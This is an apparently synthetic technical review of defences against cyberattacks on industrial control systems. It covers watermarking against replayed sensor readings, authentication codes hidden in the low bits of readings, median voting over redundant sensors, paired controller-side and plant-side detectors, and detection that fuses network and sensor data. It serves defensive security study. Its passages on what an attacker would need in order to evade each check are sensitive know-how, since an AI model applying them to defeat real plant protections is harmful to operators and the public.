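Physical watermarking tests whether sensor readings reflect the plant's current behaviour. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed it in 2009 as a defence against replayed readings. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks that the readings respond as the plant's dynamics require. This can expose a replay because the recorded readings contain the response to an old signal.

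Without such a signal, an ordinary residual test may miss a replay attack. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) describes when a standard test on the squared residuals works. If the combined dynamics of the controller and its state estimator are unstable, the gap between replayed and expected readings grows until the test detects it. The test is useless when those dynamics are stable, because the gap dies away.

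A tank shows how the test signal changes this. Let $x_t$ be the deviation of the level from its target and $u_t$ the controller's normal command. The test signal $e_t$ has variance $q$. In arbitrary units,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + e_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

where the disturbance $w_t$ has variance 1 and the measurement noise $v_t$ has variance 0.1. The controller predicts each reading and records the residual $r_t$, the reading minus the prediction. In normal operation, the prediction already includes the effect of $e_t$, so the next residual is unrelated to it. During a replay, the prediction includes a response that the old readings lack, so the next residual contains $-e_t$. The detector adds up

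$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_{t+1}\,e_t$$

and raises an alarm if $S$ is too large. The average of $S$ is zero in normal operation and about $nq$ during a replay. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the same correlation as the sign of a replay.

The test signal also pushes the level away from its target. Researchers usually measure this with the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) cost, which here is the average of the sum of $x_t^2$ and the squared total command. The best controller's LQG cost is 1.71 without the signal and $1.71 + 2.62q$ with it.

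| Variance of the signal, $q$ | Increase in control cost | Readings needed for 99% recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | about 2,600 |
| 0.1 | 15% | about 290 |
| 0.6 | 92% | about 70 |

At one reading a second, the weakest signal takes about 43 minutes to expose a replay and the strongest takes just over a minute. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) finds the same trade-off in general form, with the control cost and the guaranteed minimum evidence per reading both increasing linearly with the signal's variance. In the paper's example, the signal raises the control cost by 40%. Without a signal, the evidence from a replay falls to zero.

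Later designs detect attacks better for the same loss in control performance. In *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), spreading the test signal optimally over a plant's inputs gave the same detection delay as an equally strong signal that ignored the plant's dynamics, with a much smaller loss. For plants that respond only after several steps, comparing the readings with a delayed copy of the signal reduced the loss further. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the signal together, and chooses which inputs should carry the signal. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that learns the best signal when the plant's parameters are unknown.

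*Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) tested a plant with the same simple dynamics as the tank. Even improved passive tests detected replays poorly, but adding an active signal greatly raised the detection rate.

To defeat the check, an attacker who replaces the readings would have to know the signal as the controller sends it and fabricate readings that show the right response. An attacker who adds a constant to genuine readings doesn't need to know the signal, because the plant's response to it is still there and $S$ stays near zero. Watermarking therefore exposes replaced readings much better than slightly shifted ones. It also needs actuators that can make small adjustments, so it doesn't work with a pump that can only be on or off.

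None of these watermarking studies uses a GAN detector. A GAN could be trained on nominal data recorded with the watermark signal switched on, with the signal included in each window, so that the discriminator could learn how the readings respond to it. But a weak signal has little variance, so reducing the data to its principal components might remove it. Running the correlation test alongside the GAN would be simpler.

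### Authentication and redundant sensors

Sensor authentication attaches a code, calculated with a secret key, to each reading so that the receiver can detect values altered in transit. An attacker on the network cannot produce valid codes without the key. If the code also changes with time, replayed old readings fail the check.

Older industrial message formats may have no room for an authentication code. *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme* (2026) describes a scheme that puts the code in the last few bits of the sensor reading, which reduces the reading's precision. With one number format, the measure of control loss was 0.00005 without a code, 0.05 with a four-bit code and 13 with an eight-bit code. At the upper end, each extra bit roughly quadruples the loss, as expected if the rounding error doubles and the loss depends on its square.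 If the four bits are unpredictable, an attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing them once and about a one in a trillion chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row.

The sender and receiver must also stay synchronised. In a simulation, the scheme recovered from most lost packets, but three losses in a row caused a false alarm. The control system was unaffected.

A valid authentication code shows where a reading came from but doesn't show that the reading is correct. Bulusu describes attacks in which sound disturbs a drone's gyroscope, so the sensor itself measures the wrong motion. Authentication would accept that measurement. To defeat authentication, an attacker must control the key, the sensor or the sensor's surroundings.

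Redundant sensors address this case. Suppose a tank has three level sensors and the controller uses the median. If an attacker controls one sensor, the median still lies within the range of the two true readings. An attacker who controls two can set the median freely. More generally, a median withstands $f$ false sensors if there are at least $2f+1$ sensors. With only two sensors, the controller can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong.

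Even one trusted sensor can expose a small falsification. If two level sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres each, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 millimetres. Falsifying one sensor by 10 millimetres shifts that difference by 3.5 standard deviations. At a 1% false-positive rate, a test on a single pair of readings catches this 83% of the time, and averaging several pairs would catch it more often.

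Comparing redundant sensors works only if the sensors fail independently. If three sensors report through one controller, an attacker who compromises that controller can falsify all three readings. A GAN could receive the redundant readings as extra variables, but comparing them directly is safer if the detector uses principal components. None of the GAN detectors discussed here uses authenticated or deliberately duplicated sensors.

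### Detectors on both sides of the network

A detector beside the controller can check whether the sensor readings follow from the commands the controller sent. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second detector beside the plant, which uses a model of the controller to check whether the commands that arrive follow from the plant's true readings.

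A simplified example shows why the pair is harder to evade. Suppose a plant's output is twice its command, and the controller lowers the command by 0.5 for each unit that the output rises. An attacker adds 1 to the command on its way to the plant, which raises the output by 2 above what the controller expects. To avoid triggering the first detector, the attacker must make the reported output 2 lower than the true output. This false report makes the controller raise its command by 1. The plant now receives a command 2 higher than the controller would send for the true output, and the second detector raises an alarm.

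Xue and colleagues prove the general result for linear systems without noise. Let $a_u$ and $a_y$ be the changes to the commands and readings. Each detector stays silent only if its own set of linear equations in $a_u$ and $a_y$ holds, and the only solution to both sets is $a_u = a_y = 0$. With noise, changes small enough to stay within the thresholds can still go undetected. The proof covers only changes added to the signals, which excludes replays because they depend on the state of the plant.

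In drone simulations, the first detector missed a replay attack and a coordinated change to commands and readings, but the second detected both. Only the first detector responded to a plant fault, so using both can help operators tell faults from attacks. When a fault and a replay attack occurred together, the attack hid the fault. Unlike watermarking, the method does not reduce control performance, but the plant-side detector needs a target that is zero or follows a fixed pattern.

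The guarantee depends on the second detector receiving true readings. It does not cover an attacker who controls the plant-side device, or who controls the sensor before its value reaches either detector. Both detectors use linear models, not GANs.

### Network traffic and sensor data together

A detector can also compare the logged readings with the messages on the plant's network. *Cyber-physical anomaly detection a deep adversarial fusion of sensor and network data* (Pinto, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests this on SWaT. Two autoencoders compress ten-second windows of sensor data and network data. An attention mechanism then gives more weight to the parts of each stream that are relevant to the other, and the anomaly score measures how badly the detector rebuilds both. A GAN-style discriminator helps train the model but does not contribute to the score.

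The detector found 24 of 26 attacks. Pinto and colleagues had excluded 15 of the 41 listed attacks because they had little or no physical effect, were unsuccessful or involved a valve missing from the data. They chose the threshold using the test recording and reviewed the detector's output to judge which attacks it had found. Their counts give a precision of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Recall was 79%, so the detector missed about a fifth of the attacked readings even though it found nearly all of the 26 attacks.

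Both missed attacks changed a single point by a small amount. One opened an inlet valve, and the other falsified a pressure reading. A third attack, on a tank level, raised an alarm only after the deviation had grown large. The method therefore still has trouble detecting subtle changes.

| Version | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network data only | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Sensor data only | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Both, simply joined | 0.81 | 0.74 |
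| Both, with attention but no discriminator | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Complete detector | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Simply joining the network and sensor data raised the AUC by only 0.02 over sensor data alone. One reason may be that the network data adds little independent information. Pinto and colleagues removed fields such as the message type and kept 24 variables extracted from the device values inside the messages. In most sensor attacks on SWaT, the attacker altered a reading before it reached the controller, so the messages and the log would contain the same false value.

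An attacker who can alter readings at that point needs to control only one place. If an attacker falsified only the log, or only what the supervisory computer receives downstream of where network traffic is recorded, the two copies would disagree, and comparing them directly would reveal this without a neural network.
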